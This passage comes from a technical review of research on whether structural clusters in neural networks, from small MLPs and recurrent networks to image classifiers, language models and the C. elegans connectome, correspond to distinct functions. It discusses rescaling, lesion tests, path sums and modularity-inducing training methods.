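The networks in the first and last rows of the ring table compute exactly the same function, but the best clusters are {a, b} and {c, d} in the first and {a, c} and {b, d} in the last. The networks differ only by the rescaling mentioned earlier. A ReLU neuron replaces negative sums with zero, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its activation by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. Halving the incoming weights in the first row and doubling the outgoing ones gives the last row.

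Lange and colleagues' normalized measures avoid this problem. Multiplying a neuron's activation by c multiplies its covariance with another neuron by c and its own variance by c², so c cancels when the covariance is divided by the square root of the variances. It also cancels in the other three measures. The unnormalized versions can change if different neurons have different values of c.

The studies that cluster neurons by weight generally do not correct for rescaling. Filan and colleagues describe the problem in an appendix, but they correct for it only when they train networks with a penalty that encourages clusterability. After each training step, they rescale every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias sum to 2. Without this correction, training could lower the n-cut just by rescaling neurons, leaving the network no more modular.

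When measuring ordinary networks, Filan and colleagues adjust only for batch normalization, a separate operation that rescales activations between layers. Hod and colleagues do the same. Neither study reports how much rescaling the neurons first would change its clusters.

A fixed length gives every rescaled version of a network the same clusters, but those clusters can depend on the length chosen. In the ring with weights of 2 and 1, a length of √2 makes all the weights equal and produces a tie, a length of 2 groups the neurons by input, and a length of 1 groups them by output. A more neutral rule is to make each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal in length. This rule always gives a tie for the ring, which is correct because both groupings describe the network equally well. An L2 penalty pushes training toward equal lengths, because rescaling a neuron to equal lengths minimizes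 its sum of squared weights.

Clusters can depend partly on differences in scale that have no effect on what the network does. This doesn't mean that the published clusters are arbitrary, because training starts from weights of a standard size, and neurons in the same layer may stay on similar scales.

### Combining both directions

*Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) groups the neurons in a layer by their connections to both neighbouring layers. Neurons in the same layer have no connections to one another, so the method groups neurons with similar patterns of connections instead of neurons that are densely connected to each other.

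They count a connection as present if its weight is above a threshold. Each group c has a share of the layer's neurons, π_c, and two lists of probabilities. In one list, τ_ci is the probability that a connection into the group comes from neuron i in the previous layer. In the other, τ′_cj is the probability that a connection out of the group goes to neuron j in the next layer. The probability that neuron k belongs to group c is then proportional to

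$$\pi_c\prod_i \tau_{ci}^{\,A_{ik}}\prod_j {\tau'_{cj}}^{\,B_{kj}}$$

where A_ik and B_kj are 1 if the connection is present and 0 if not. An algorithm alternates between estimating the groups and estimating the probabilities.

In the ring, this method gives the groupings by input and by output exactly the same likelihood. The threshold discards the sizes of the weights, so rescaling matters only if it moves a weight across the threshold. (Their networks use sigmoid neurons, whose smooth S-shaped response rules out exact rescaling anyway.)

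Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on data from three separate networks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs. They trained one larger network on all the data together, and the method divided it into the three original parts. When they added bundles of connections between the original networks before generating the data, the method still worked almost perfectly with up to seven bundles, but not with eight or more. Three independent networks are the easiest case, because neurons that share inputs also share outputs. The upstream and downstream groupings are identical, so combining them loses nothing.

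In the same experiments, networks with a higher modularity score tended to make smaller errors on new data when the three parts were independent, with a correlation of −0.58 for one choice of settings. The relationship disappeared when the inputs of the three parts became strongly dependent. It was also absent (−0.03) in networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018), still groups neurons by both their incoming and outgoing connections, now including the connections' signs, but describes each group's function in two separate lists. The first list records how much the group's activations change when an input is replaced with its average value. The second records how much each output changes when the group's activations are replaced with their averages, a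 form of mean ablation. For {a, b} in the ring, the lists would show that the group depends only on input 1 and affects both outputs equally. Separate lists therefore show when a group is specialized only in its inputs or only in its outputs.

Later that year, Watanabe (2018) clustered neurons by function instead of weights in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*. The method lists each neuron's correlation with every input and every output, then repeatedly merges the groups of neurons with the most similar lists. This produces clusters at every level of detail.

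One network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrots in Japan from the previous 36 months' prices. At the coarsest level, its neurons formed three clusters with similar correlations to the outputs, strongest for carrots and weakest for radish, so clustering by outputs alone could have merged all three. But one cluster relied on prices from one month earlier and from one, two and three years earlier, another mainly on prices from eight, 20 and 32 months earlier, and the third on nearly all months about equally.

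However, correlation with an output is a weak measure of downstream function. In the ring with equal weights, a and b have the same activation, so a is as strongly correlated with output 2 as b is, although a has no connection to it. All four neurons have a correlation of about 0.71 with both outputs, so the method would group them by input and miss the grouping by output. Differences in input correlations could also easily outweigh differences in output correlations in Watanabe's digit networks, which had 196 input pixels and only ten outputs.

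### Recurrent networks and language models

Lange and colleagues hoped that others would apply their methods to larger and recurrent networks. Later studies have examined function in such networks, but those described here do not compare upstream with downstream clusters as Lange and colleagues did.

In one task from *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks to remember two independent bits, each set by brief pulses. They also penalized the mutual information between two groups of neurons, which is how much the activity of one group reveals about that of the other. The networks performed well and developed clear separation in their patterns of correlation, but only moderate separation in their weights.

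The separation in correlations also appeared before the change in wiring. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialization probably drives the change in wiring. The order is some evidence for this, but doesn't establish it, partly because one score may be more sensitive to small changes than the other. If function generally separates before wiring does, clusters based on weights could miss functional groups that already exist. But the penalty acted directly on activity, so we might expect functional separation to come first here even if it doesn't in ordinary training.

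Researchers often identify the function of a group of neurons in a language model from what activates it. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, into 10, 15 or 20 modules. A language model then summarizes the texts that activate each module most. With 10 modules, one receives the label "Algorithmic Programming", and with 20 it splits into more specialized modules, including one for analysing and debugging code. These labels describe upstream function, so a module that responds to code does not necessarily help the model write it.

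Similar inputs can also make two tasks appear to share a function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the neurons involved in 46 tasks from four cognitive domains overlap. Tasks in the same domain might use the same neurons merely because their prompts have similar meanings, so the researchers measured prompt similarity in four ways. The effect of domain on neuron overlap remained after they controlled for each measure. This makes similar prompts a less likely explanation, though it does not show that the shared neurons have the same effect on the output.

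Using either kind of similarity also assumes that individual neurons are the right things to group. Lange and colleagues defend this assumption with a result from statistics, that clustering the individual dimensions of a space can often find independent subspaces. For a neural network, that works only if the subspaces line up with neurons. Saha and colleagues found cases where they don't, in vision and language models as well as in the recurrent networks described earlier. In the language models, processing grammar and processing meaning involved the same neurons, but removing different subspaces could disrupt each one separately. Clustering those neurons by what drives them or by what they drive would not separate the two functions.

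## Networks built from modules with a known wiring

If a cluster in a trained network has no distinct function, the clustering algorithm may have divided the network in the wrong place. Researchers can rule out this explanation by building the modules themselves. They set the number of connections between modules before training, then measure whether the modules develop different functions.

### Two modules with one digit each

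In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a very simple network of this kind, with two modules of 100 neurons each. Their 2025 journal version uses 25 neurons per module in its first experiment and then varies the design. Every neuron connects to all the neurons in its module, and activity circulates for several time steps before the network produces its output. Only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exists in each direction. In the 2021 networks, training could move these cross-connections but not change their number.

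Each module receives one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module can therefore identify its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. Because the modules need to share so little information, the task should make it easy for them to specialize.

The fraction p determines the modularity score Q. With n neurons per module, there are 2n² connections inside the modules (counting each neuron's connection to itself) and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Each module has half of all the connection ends, so chance would put ¼ + ¼ = ½ of the connections inside. Subtracting this gives

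$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

For modules of 100 neurons:

| p | Cross-connections in each direction | Share of a neuron's connections that leave its module | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |

With two equal modules, the modularity score Q cannot exceed 0.5, so a network with a Q of 0.41 is strongly modular by the usual standards of network science.

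### Measuring specialization

In the 2025 version, Béna and Goodman measure how closely each module is linked to each digit in three ways:

- *Probing.* They freeze the trained network and train a separate network to name one of the digits from the activity of one module alone. The score is its accuracy.
- *Ablation.* They train a readout to name the digits from both modules together, then disable one module. The score reflects how much accuracy falls for each digit.
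- *Correlation.* They keep one digit the same, change the other, and measure how similar the module's activity remains. If a module represents only its own digit, changing the other one should make little difference.

They rescale each score so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Write s(A,1) for the link between module A and digit 1. The specialization of the whole network is then

$$F=\frac{1}{2}\Big|\big[s(A,1)-s(A,2)\big]-\big[s(B,1)-s(B,2)\big]\Big|$$

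For example, suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other module's digit 55 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5. If both modules have these scores, F is 0.4. Even the ideal solution would score slightly below 1. If a module encodes only whether the other digit is odd or even, five digits remain possible, so a probe could still identify the digit 20 per cent of the time, and F would be about 0.89.

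This kind of ablation differs from the earlier lesion experiments because the readout identifies both digits rather than performing the network's own task. All three measures show which digits a module carries information about, but not how much the network's answers depend on that information. The difference matters because a module can carry information without having learned to process it. In 2021, Béna and Goodman found that a readout could identify digits very well from a whole module even if the module's recurrent weights were random. They therefore passed each module's output through a layer of only five neurons for their retraining measure.

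### Specialization only near the maximum

In the 2021 networks, specialization measured by correlation or by retraining through the five neurons did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible cross-connections remained. The third measure counted how many weights each module contained from the 5 per cent that best allowed the network to recognise a given digit. It rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4.

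In the 2025 networks, specialization was also weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. Accuracy on the task increased with p, so the most specialized networks were not the most accurate.

The rise looks so sudden partly because cutting the cross-connections from 1,000 to 100 raises Q only from 0.41 to 0.49. Even a gradual change over that range looks like a jump when plotted against Q. The relationship is clearer when plotted against p on a logarithmic scale. On either scale, the main result is that two modules can each have 91 per cent of their connections inside and still both carry information about both digits.

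The clusters in ordinary trained networks are much less separate. In the pruned MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues, about 74 per cent of a typical cluster's edge weight led out of it, compared with 9 per cent of the connections here. The figures are not directly comparable, because dividing a network into 12 clusters cuts more connections than dividing it into two. Still, if modules as separate as these are not guaranteed to specialize, the less separate clusters in ordinary networks are not either.

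Clusters found in trained networks may still be informative. Béna and Goodman imposed the division before training, while ordinary clusters come from weights that training produced. Those weights may reflect what the network learned, even if the clusters are poorly separated. The experiment is strong evidence that separate wiring is not enough to produce separate functions, but weaker evidence about whether learned wiring can reveal functions that already exist.

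### What else affects specialization

Specialization depends on how correlated the inputs are, as well as on the number of cross-connections. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be equal, strong correlation prevented specialization. Their explanation is that knowing one digit then reveals a lot about the other. The effect is partly a result of how F is defined. If the digits were always equal, a probe could identify both from either module, so F would be zero even without any cross-connections. The modules specialized more strongly when they saw letters drawn from two separate sets.

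Modules specialized much less when both received both digits than when each received only its own. When both received both digits, module size affected specialization most, and modules specialized when they were too small for one to recognize both digits. When each received only its own digit, the number of cross-connections had the most effect, because information about the other digit could reach a module only through them. Béna and Goodman conclude that scarce resources encourage specialization.

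The modules could share a readout or have one each. With separate readouts, the network used the answer of whichever module gave the larger output. One module often came to make most of the decisions, which required it to have information about both digits, while the other supplied context. This lowers the specialization score. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that deciding and supplying context are also different functions, but their measures don't detect this kind of specialization.

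The main result comes from an experiment that varied Q in modules with separate readouts. Modules with a shared readout specialized more, even without such extreme limits on size or connections, so the value of Q at which specialization appears depends on the design. The 2021 paper suggests that it may also depend on the task. The modules needed to exchange only one bit, far less than even a few connections could carry. Specialization might appear at a different Q in a task that required more exchange.

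Specialization also changed within a single trial, so measuring it only at the end would miss these changes. In networks with many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. It then stayed level if the images did not change, but kept falling if they contained noise that varied from step to step, because each step brought new information worth sharing. In another test, the digits appeared at different times. When only one was visible, both modules began to specialize in it. Once both digits were visible, each module specialized in its own digit for a while before specialization declined.

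It is unclear how far these results apply to larger networks. Béna and Goodman trained only small networks on simple tasks, always by supervised learning. They point out that a simple setup might prevent specialization that would appear in a richer one, such as a network with many modules and tasks. They also measured only the two modules they had built, so they would have missed any group of neurons that had a distinct function but included members of both modules. Still, these small networks are enough to show that a high Q alone does not guarantee specialization, even when the task divides neatly in two.

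### Paths of several steps

Q may predict function so poorly because it counts only direct connections. In a recurrent network, information can also travel from neuron to neuron over several time steps. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (Sharma, Goodman and Akarca, 2026) tested whether the paths between inputs and outputs describe a network's function better than its direct connections do.

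They trained recurrent networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs. In the simplest task, the inputs formed four groups of four, and each group gave noisy readings of one number over five time steps. The network had to report the number for each group, so each output should depend only on the inputs in its own group. To find out which inputs could influence which outputs, Sharma and colleagues added up all the paths of up to six steps:

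$$R=\sum_{k=2}^{6}(\alpha W^*)^k$$

Here W* is the network's weight matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. Each entry in the k-th power of W* is the sum of the products of the weights along every k-step path from one neuron to another. α is set to 0.8, which makes longer paths count less. The sum starts at k = 2 because an input needs at least two steps to reach an output through the hidden layer.

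They compared the input-output part of R, and separately the weights between hidden neurons, with the pattern of influence that would solve each task best:

| Task | Correlation for path sums | Correlation for hidden weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging within groups | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtracting between groups | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Adding between groups | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplying between groups | 0.92 | 0.03 |

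The high correlations show that path sums recover the network's overall function well. The low ones are harder to interpret, because nothing in training makes the first hidden neuron correspond to the first input. If the hidden neurons formed four perfectly separate groups but were in a shuffled order, their weights would still correlate poorly with the ideal pattern. A clustering algorithm would find those groups anyway, because it ignores the order. The low correlations are therefore not good evidence that clusters of hidden neurons lack distinct functions.

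Another test shows that path sums also capture timing. The networks received useful readings at every other time step and only noise at the steps between. Paths of k steps carry the input that arrived k − 2 steps before the end, so the paths of two, four and six steps carried the useful readings. The four groups appeared clearly in those paths and mostly disappeared in the paths of three and five steps.

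Sharma and colleagues suggest that structural modularity leads to functional modularity only if the paths also respect the boundaries between modules. They propose this as a possible explanation for the results of Béna and Goodman but do not test it on those networks. A simple calculation shows how it could work. If all connections count equally, the share of k-step paths that start in one module and end in the other is

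$$\frac{1-(2Q)^k}{2}$$

The 2021 networks ran for five time steps, which leaves four steps between hidden neurons. When Q is 0.41, only 9 per cent of direct connections cross between the modules, but about 28 per cent of four-step paths end in the other module. When Q is 0.49, the figures are 1 per cent and 4 per cent. Repeated steps therefore undo much of the separation that Q describes. The calculation ignores the sizes and signs of the weights, so it shows how easily information could spread but not how much the trained networks used these paths.

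### When linear modules specialize

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied the same question mathematically in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*. They used linear networks, in which neurons only add up weighted inputs, because one can calculate exactly what these networks learn.

In one example, an agent must find one of eight objects, each of which is large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives these three features and a separate signal that identifies the object. Some of the network's outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to each object.

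A network could calculate the feature-based outputs from the features alone, which would also work for objects it has never seen. It can learn this rule from three examples if none is redundant, and four objects chosen at random are enough 91 per cent of the time. The network could instead memorise the output for each object's identity, which requires seeing all eight objects. Jarvis and colleagues count a module as specialized only if its feature-based outputs don't depend on identity at all.

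They prove that a network without modules never meets this standard, for any dataset of this type. However, the standard is very strict. It follows from their equations that, if the network trains on every object, the part of each feature-based output that comes from identity is

$$\frac{k r^2}{2^n+k r^2}$$

where n is the number of features, k is the number of copies of the identity signal and r is its strength. With three features and one identity signal of strength 1, it is one-ninth. With ten features it is about 0.1 per cent. The theorem rules out perfect specialization, but the failure can be very small.

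Dividing a network into modules helps only if each module has the right inputs and outputs. Jarvis and colleagues first considered two modules that each received all the inputs, one producing the feature-based outputs and the other producing the unique ones. The feature module still relied partly on identity, and it specialized completely only when its inputs were limited to the features. If the feature module also produced even some of the unique outputs, dividing the outputs no longer helped.

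A similar test used a nonlinear network and pictures of three digits in a row. The network had to name each digit separately and choose one of 1,000 labels for the whole number. In an ordinary CNN, the error in naming the digits could not fall fully until the error in labeling the whole number had also fallen. In a network split into two streams, one for each task, the stream that named the digits made almost no errors on new pictures. Both streams received the whole picture, so separating the outputs was enough to get this result here. The pictures contained no explicit identity signal that a module could misuse.

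In both the theory and the two-digit experiments, correlations can prevent specialization. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module that should learn to detect red. If many of the red objects in its training images carry a Ferrari logo, the module will learn to use the logo too. Sparse connections do not solve this, because the misleading information is in the module's own input. To prevent it, a designer would have to know the right division of the task in advance.

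### Image networks with built-in branches

Some image classifiers divide their functions between separate parts, although nobody designed them to. The classic case is AlexNet, an early classifier whose designers split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch learned to detect black-and-white edges and the other colours.

Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found the same division each time AlexNet was retrained. It also appeared in other networks with the first few layers split in two, and after training on photographs of places instead of objects. They propose that a feedback loop causes the division. If the start of a branch happens to detect colours, the later part learns to use them, which leads the start to detect more colours.

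These branches exchange no information until after the second layer. In that respect they resemble Béna and Goodman's modules with no cross-connections, so the two results are compatible. But both branches receive the whole image, which reduced specialization in the two-digit networks. Modules that receive the same input can therefore still specialize if the task requires many different features.

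The evidence from AlexNet's later layers, which also have branches, is much weaker. Voss and colleagues found no clear overall division there. They saw what seemed to be dozens of small clusters of similar neurons, each in one branch or the other, but could not be confident that these were more than noise.

Clearer cases of specialized branches occur deeper in InceptionV1, another image classifier, especially in branches that contain only a small part of a layer. One branch has 32 of a layer's 256 neurons but contains all nine of the layer's detectors for colour against black and white. In the next layer, a branch with 96 of 480 neurons contains all 30 detectors for curves and related shapes. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the first result would occur less than once in 10⁸ trials and the second less than once in 10²⁰.

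These odds do not show that the branching caused the specialization, because both branches also use larger filters than the rest of their layers. Voss and colleagues reply that the two branches specialize in different things despite having filters of the same size and being in neighbouring layers with fairly similar features. This makes filter size unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could still have an effect that depends on the layer.

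They also looked for the same division in InceptionV1, whose first layers have no branches. They took the absolute values of the weights between its first two convolutional layers and calculated the main patterns of connection between neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate detectors of fine and coarse detail. Spectral clustering of a weight graph uses similar mathematics.

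This is some of the most direct evidence that wiring can reveal function, because the division comes from the weights of an ordinary trained network. But it covers only two layers near the input, and it shows only what the neurons respond to, since Voss and colleagues did not remove either group to see what the network would lose.

### A worm with a known wiring diagram

Biologists have mapped nearly all the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Separately, they have identified several of its functional circuits by removing neurons and observing changes in behaviour. Pan, Chatterjee and Sinha (2010), in *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, divided most of the neurons into six modules by their wiring, with a Q of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for randomized networks. Seven known functional circuits did not match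 the modules one to one, and a circuit could span several modules. But related circuits were spread over the modules in similar ways, even those for feeding and exploration, which have no neurons in common. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, found ten groups that correspond to broad kinds of behaviour, but warned that their exact boundaries may be arbitrary.

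Measurements of signals between neurons agree less well with the wiring. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also send signals outside their direct connections. *Network architecture of neural signaling in C. elegans* reports that the signals form six modules whose boundaries do not match those of the wiring. One exception is the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons form a distinct group in both networks, according to *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*. The pharynx is also unusually isolated, since it connects to the rest of the nervous system through a single class of neurons in Emmons's wiring diagram.

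## Training networks to form clusters and checking whether they specialize

Béna and Goodman fixed the number of connections between their modules before training. A less strict method starts with every connection and adds a term to the training objective that rewards separation into groups. Training then balances separation against accuracy, so connections between groups can remain if the task needs them. Filan and colleagues used this method on MLPs in 2021 and got more clusterable networks with little loss of accuracy. Later studies also tested whether the groups have different functions.

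### A reward for weight inside groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, split the neurons on each side of a weight matrix W into k equal groups and pair them off, so that group 1 on the input side belongs with group 1 on the output side. The clusterability of the matrix is the share of squared weight that stays inside the pairs:

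$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same pair}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

Training then minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda C$$

where L_CE is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the reward. Because of the squares, one weight of 2 counts as much as four weights of 1, so training pushes hardest against large connections between groups. Unlike the n-cut, C requires no search for groups, because the researchers choose them beforehand.

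With random weights, C is about 1/k, and ordinary training leaves it close to that. When Golechha and colleagues used an algorithm to find two groups in a CIFAR-10 network, C was 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was 0.24 with four groups, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. Training with the reward for two passes through the data raised it to 0.97.

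The groups were consecutive blocks of neurons, usually four blocks in all. This choice does no harm in a network trained from scratch, because the order of neurons in a hidden layer has no meaning. But Golechha and colleagues also applied the reward to GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, language models that were already trained. The blocks there cut across whatever groups the models had already formed, so each block was less likely to end up with its own function.

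A high C also does not guarantee that every group is separate. Suppose two neurons each have squared incoming weights that add up to 1. The first gets all of this total from its own group and the second gets only half, so C is 0.75. In a ReLU network, the rescaling described earlier can multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 without changing the output. This raises C to 0.995, although the second neuron still gets half of its total from other groups.

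### What the separated groups do

Golechha and colleagues tested whether a group was sufficient for recognizing a class by setting all the other groups to zero, and whether it was necessary by setting only that group to zero.

In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. Another was sufficient for recognizing ships and also helped with airplanes and birds. But blocks of neurons in a network trained without the reward also specialized in particular classes. Those blocks are effectively random groups, so the specialization can't be attributed to the reward.

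Gemma was tested on chemistry questions from several categories, and its groups hardly specialized in any of them, with or without the reward. The clustered model also did worse overall. In the clustered GPT-2 model, no single group could make the right prediction by itself for about 80 per cent of examples. Other GPT-2 results are hard to interpret. According to the main text, most examples can be solved by only one or two of the four groups. An appendix to the first version counts the groups that fail, and the conclusion there is nearly the opposite.

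*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, a 2024 workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots, reported that clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. A later paper first appeared in February 2025 as *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*. Its July 2025 revision also reports smaller circuits, but no more specialization than in ordinary networks.

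To measure a circuit, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognizing a class and counted the weights that were left. Circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 61 per cent more weights on average than those in the clustered network. They argue that this is not just because the reward removes connections between groups, since there are only 1,024 of these in a network of 271,424 weights. That count seems to be wrong, because a 64-by-64 matrix divided into four groups has 1,024 connections inside the groups and 3,072 between them. Even so, 3,072 is only 1.1 per cent of the network. Losing these connections could explain the whole difference only if the clustered circuits had about 5,000 weights or fewer.

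Smaller circuits are easier to study, but the result doesn't show that the groups have distinct functions, because two classes can have small circuits that use the same neurons.

One likely reason for the lack of extra specialization is that the reward covered too little of the network. In the CIFAR-10 network, it applied to a single matrix between two hidden layers. The layer before could still send information from the whole picture to every group, and the layer after could use every group for every class. Jarvis and colleagues found that a module with access to the wrong inputs will often use them, and C does not restrict which inputs reach a group. Another reason, suggested by Golechha and colleagues, is that they may have looked for functions at the wrong level. For example, a group that detects wheels would not look specialized in a test on whole classes if the network uses it to recognize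 several kinds of vehicle.

### Making groups compete for inputs

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, from August 2026, Baptiste Rossigneux and Karim Haroun instead trained groups of neurons to respond to different inputs, without putting any pressure on the weights between groups.

Each group's energy E_k is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. A formula called softmax turns the energies for an image x into shares that add up to 1:

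$$q_k(x)=\frac{e^{E_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{E_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The smaller τ is, the more the shares favour the most active group. That group stays on, and the network sets the others to zero. The training objective includes two entropy terms:

$$L_{\text{route}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(q(x_i)\big)-H(\bar q)$$

Here H is entropy, B is the number of images in a batch and q̄ is the average of their shares. Lowering the first term concentrates each image's shares on one group. Raising the entropy of q̄ spreads the images over all the groups. Without this second term, one group could dominate, because a group that receives more images gets more training and then receives even more.

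Suppose there are two groups and every image gives them shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Both entropies are 0.33, so L_route is zero. If half the images instead give shares of 0.1 and 0.9, the first entropy is still 0.33 but the second rises to 0.69. L_route falls to −0.37, so training favours having different groups handle different images.

Neither term uses the class labels, so the groups could just as well divide the images by brightness as by subject. To find out, Rossigneux and Haroun calculated the mutual information between an image's class c and its winning group k:

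$$I=\sum_{c,k}p(c,k)\ln\frac{p(c,k)}{p(c)\,p(k)}$$

This is zero if knowing the class does not help predict the winning group. With four groups, it can reach ln 4, or about 1.39, when each class always goes to the same group and all groups win equally often.

They compared three versions of a small image classifier. The classifier had three hidden layers of 512 neurons each, with four groups in the second layer. The plain version had ordinary training, and the clustered version used the reward from Golechha and colleagues. ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100 each have 100 classes.

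| Network | ImageNet-100: accuracy | ImageNet-100: information | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.8% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| Clustered | 57.7% | 0.05 | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| Competitive | 57.8% | 0.65 | 48.9% | 0.49 |

On ImageNet-100, the winning group carried 13 times as much information about the class in the competitive network as in the clustered one. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. The method also worked in larger networks. In ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, competition in one layer raised this information about the class from 0.07 to 1.12 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

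Rossigneux and Haroun's results give little support to their criticism that the clustering reward reduces accuracy. The reward reduced accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet-100, compared with 0.9 for competition, and neither reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### Which group responds and which group matters

The information score suits the competitive network unusually well because the score depends entirely on which group is most active for each image, and that network was trained to make one group clearly more active than the rest. In the other networks, the groups may be about equally active, so small differences determine which one is most active. A group could still matter a great deal for some classes without being the most active group when images of those classes appear.

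Rossigneux and Haroun therefore also ran lesion tests on ImageNet-100. They assigned each class to the group that won it most often. They then removed each group in turn and compared the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on that group's classes with the drop on all the others.

| Network | Hidden layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap | Most classes assigned to one group |
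|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 39 |
| Clustered | second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 69 |
| Competitive | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 28 |
| Plain | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 45 |
| Clustered | third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 86 |
| Competitive | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 28 |

The plain network's groups are arbitrary blocks, so its rows provide a baseline for random groups. Even if groups have no special roles, removing the one that is most active for a class will tend to hurt that class more than others. In the second layer, the competitive network's gap is only slightly larger than this baseline (11.0 points against 10.6), while the clustered network's gap is about twice the baseline. In the third layer, the competitive network has the largest gap. Its more consistent advantage is that classes are spread evenly across its groups, with 23 to 28 in each,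 while one group in the clustered network has 86 of the 100 classes and the other three share 14. These results come from one trained network of each kind, so small differences may be due to chance.

The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, because both found class-specific damage when they removed groups, with and without the reward. Rossigneux and Haroun also recorded which group was most active, and by that measure they found almost no specialization in either case. The main conflict is over the effect of clustering. When Rossigneux and Haroun removed groups, the gaps were larger with the reward than without it, but Golechha and colleagues saw no such gain.

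Another experiment by Rossigneux and Haroun shows that a group can respond to a class without being able to handle it alone. They trained a network with the two entropy terms but left all the groups switched on. The groups still came to respond to different classes, but they could not reliably handle those classes alone when the researchers later switched off all but the winning group, because each group had been able to rely on the others during training.

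### Modules that one can see

In these experiments the researchers chose the groups. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, let groups form by themselves, by making long connections expensive. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position on a plane and adds a cost for each connection:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}|$$

L_pred is the prediction error, w_ijk is the weight from neuron j in one layer to neuron k in the next, and d_ijk is the distance between them. A similar penalty applies to biases. If all distances were equal, the weight term would be an ordinary L1 penalty, which removes connections regardless of where they lead. Including the distances encourages neurons that work together to be close to each other.

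Gradient descent can get stuck with two cooperating neurons far apart. So every few hundred steps, the method checks pairs of neurons in the same layer and, if swapping them would shorten the connections, swaps them along with their weights. A swap does not change the network's output.

In one test, the network had to calculate x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. A drawing of its weights shows that it split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. In another test, it had to calculate the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one layer, all the information passed through a single active neuron, whose activation closely followed the sum under the square root. These are among the clearest matches between wiring and function in any trained network, but the tasks were tiny and had an obvious structure.

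The loss in performance varied by task. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, while error on the distance formula rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

Modules that are visible in a network's wiring do not always have different functions. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. The network formed three separate modules, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. It seems likely that each module narrows down the answer and that the network usually needs all three to pick the right one. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, which seems to fit less well because two agreeing voters would still win without the third. On either explanation, all three modules contribute to the same calculation on every input. A lesion test with one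 overall score can show that each module matters, but not whether their functions differ.

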